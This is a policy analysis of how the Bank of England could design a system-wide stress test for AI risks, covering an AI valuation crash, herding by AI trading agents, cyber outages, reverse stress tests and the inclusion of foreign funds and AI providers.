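Some foreign tests offer useful methods, although they had no AI scenario. In 2024 the ECB tested how 109 banks would respond to a cyber attack that had already got past their defences, which let it concentrate on recovery. The same year, the Federal Reserve estimated that the largest US banks would lose $70 billion to $85 billion if five large hedge funds failed during a market shock, but could absorb the loss. An AI exercise would have to combine the two scenarios, with systems and funds failing in the same week.

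Other authorities have worked on rules for individual firms. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for managing AI risks at financial firms. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Stability Board has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, covering management oversight, testing and incident handling. Such rules should reduce errors inside each firm, but a firm could follow all 12 practices and still sell at the same time as everyone else.

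### Choosing the shock

If the Bank put a share crash, herding and a cyber attack into one scenario, it would probably get terrible results without knowing which part had caused them. Testing only one of the three would miss their combinations, which are the main reason to run the exercise.

The Bank could choose one main shock and ask a few extra questions about a second. The main shock should probably be a loss of confidence in AI profits, because that would put so much new debt at risk. An unexpected success for AI would hurt different lenders, such as those with loans to software companies, and the private markets exercise already covers some of them.

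Firms would first say how they would respond to the crash. They would then answer again for a single day, on the assumption that they could not transfer securities for 48 hours. Their combined forced sales might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Systems working | Systems down for 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Calm markets | None | £1 billion |
| AI crash | £4 billion | £9 billion |

Separate tests would give total sales of £5 billion, but the two shocks together produce £9 billion. Bank staff could estimate the calm-market figures themselves, so firms would have to answer only one more question.

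### Setting severity without a precedent

Exercise designers can model a fall in share prices on the dotcom crash. They have no such precedent for AI agents that all sell at once, and past cyber attacks are becoming a less useful guide. In July 2026 Bailey told MPs that frontier AI "raises the bar" for what counts as a severe but plausible scenario, because attacks are likely to become faster and more complex.

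One way around this is a reverse stress test, which starts with a failure and works out what would cause it. Suppose gilt dealers will buy £6 billion in a day before the market seizes up, and 50 funds could each sell £400 million. The market seizes up if more than 15 of them sell on the same day. The Bank can then investigate whether at least 16 of the funds use AI tools similar enough to make them all sell at once. If only five do, herding by AI is unlikely to cause this failure unless other sellers join in, but if 30 do, the scenario is plausible even though it has never happened.

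The ECB chose this method for geopolitical risk, another subject with few useful precedents. For its 2026 test, it asked 110 banks to identify events that would cut their capital ratios by at least three percentage points. Banks may prefer to describe unlikely disasters, so supervisors still have to judge the answers.

According to Breeden, the industry group that the Bank co-chairs has already published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. The Bank could build on these for the cyber part of the exercise.

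### Asking firms what their AI would do

In the first system-wide exercise, the Bank of England could ask a fund manager what the fund would sell and why. A fund that relies on an AI agent may not be able to answer those questions. In July the Bank said it was hard to anticipate AI outputs reliably, or to set dependable limits on autonomous systems when market conditions can change quickly. The same agent may also make different choices if it gets the same news twice.

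Firms could run their agents through the scenario many times in a closed system, without real money. If an agent sold in 60 of 100 runs, the firm would report a 60% chance of selling, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

But the Bank would be wrong to simply add up these answers, because they don't show whether the firms would all sell together. Suppose 50 firms each report a 60% chance of selling. If their agents decide independently, about 30 firms will sell, and rarely fewer than 23 or more than 37. If the agents all react to the same details in the news, all 50 firms might sell in 60% of runs and none in the rest.

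No firm could tell from its own results whether the agents were herding or deciding mostly independently. The Bank could find out by writing 100 slightly different versions of the same day, sending all of them to every firm, and counting how many firms sold in each version. A count that stayed near 30 would suggest that the agents mostly decided independently, while one that jumped between very low and very high numbers would reveal herding.

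Most firms use AI to advise people, so the Bank would learn more by also testing those people. Traders could spend a day working through the scenario with their usual AI tools, and the Bank would see whether they questioned the advice or followed it. A written answer from the risk department would probably not reveal this.

### Including firms the Bank does not supervise

Many of the companies that would matter most in an AI crisis are foreign, and some are not financial firms. Bailey warned the G20 that the risks from frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

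The Bank could invite AI developers and cloud companies to answer a short list of questions without asking them to model losses. It might ask how long they would need to restore a service, which customers they would restore first, and whether they would shut down a model that attackers were abusing. Shutting down the model could protect the public but also cut off banks that used it for their own defence. The Bank is already talking directly to leading AI companies. They may refuse to share commercially sensitive plans, but even a general answer would be more useful than guesses from 50 financial firms.

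Foreign hedge funds are harder to include, though the Bank can learn a lot from the banks that lend to them. Suppose a fund has borrowed £3 billion from each of three banks. Each bank may believe it could ask for its money back without causing trouble, and none knows what the other two plan to do. If all three ask on the same day, the fund has to find £9 billion. The Bank could spot this risk by combining the lenders' answers, even if the fund refused to take part.

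This method would reveal what lenders would demand but not what the fund would sell to meet those demands. It would also miss loans from banks that do not report to UK authorities, and the Bank admits that its data on non-banks are patchy. A joint exercise with the Federal Reserve or the ECB would fill more of the gaps, but it would take longer to arrange, and regulators would have to agree on what confidential information they could share.

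### Keeping the scenario current

AI models could advance by several generations during an exercise that takes a year and a half. The US government's stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shows the danger of leaving a test unchanged. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by W. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, found that the regulator never updated the model while the test was in force, and that the scenario's fall in house prices was too mild. The government had to take control of both companies in 2008.

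The Bank could fix the financial part of an AI scenario at the start, because assumed falls in share prices and rises in borrowing costs do not go out of date quickly. It could wait until just before firms start work to set the technical assumptions, such as what AI agents can do or how fast an attack spreads, and revise them before the second round.

Changing the assumptions between the rounds would create a new problem, because the second round is meant to capture how firms' reactions affect each other, as Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system-wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025) explains. If forced sales rose by £2 billion between the rounds, the Bank would not know whether firms were reacting to each other or to the new assumptions. It could ask ten firms to answer the second round twice, once with the old assumptions and once with the new ones.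 If their two sets of answers barely differed, the Bank could attribute most of the increase to firms' reactions to each other.
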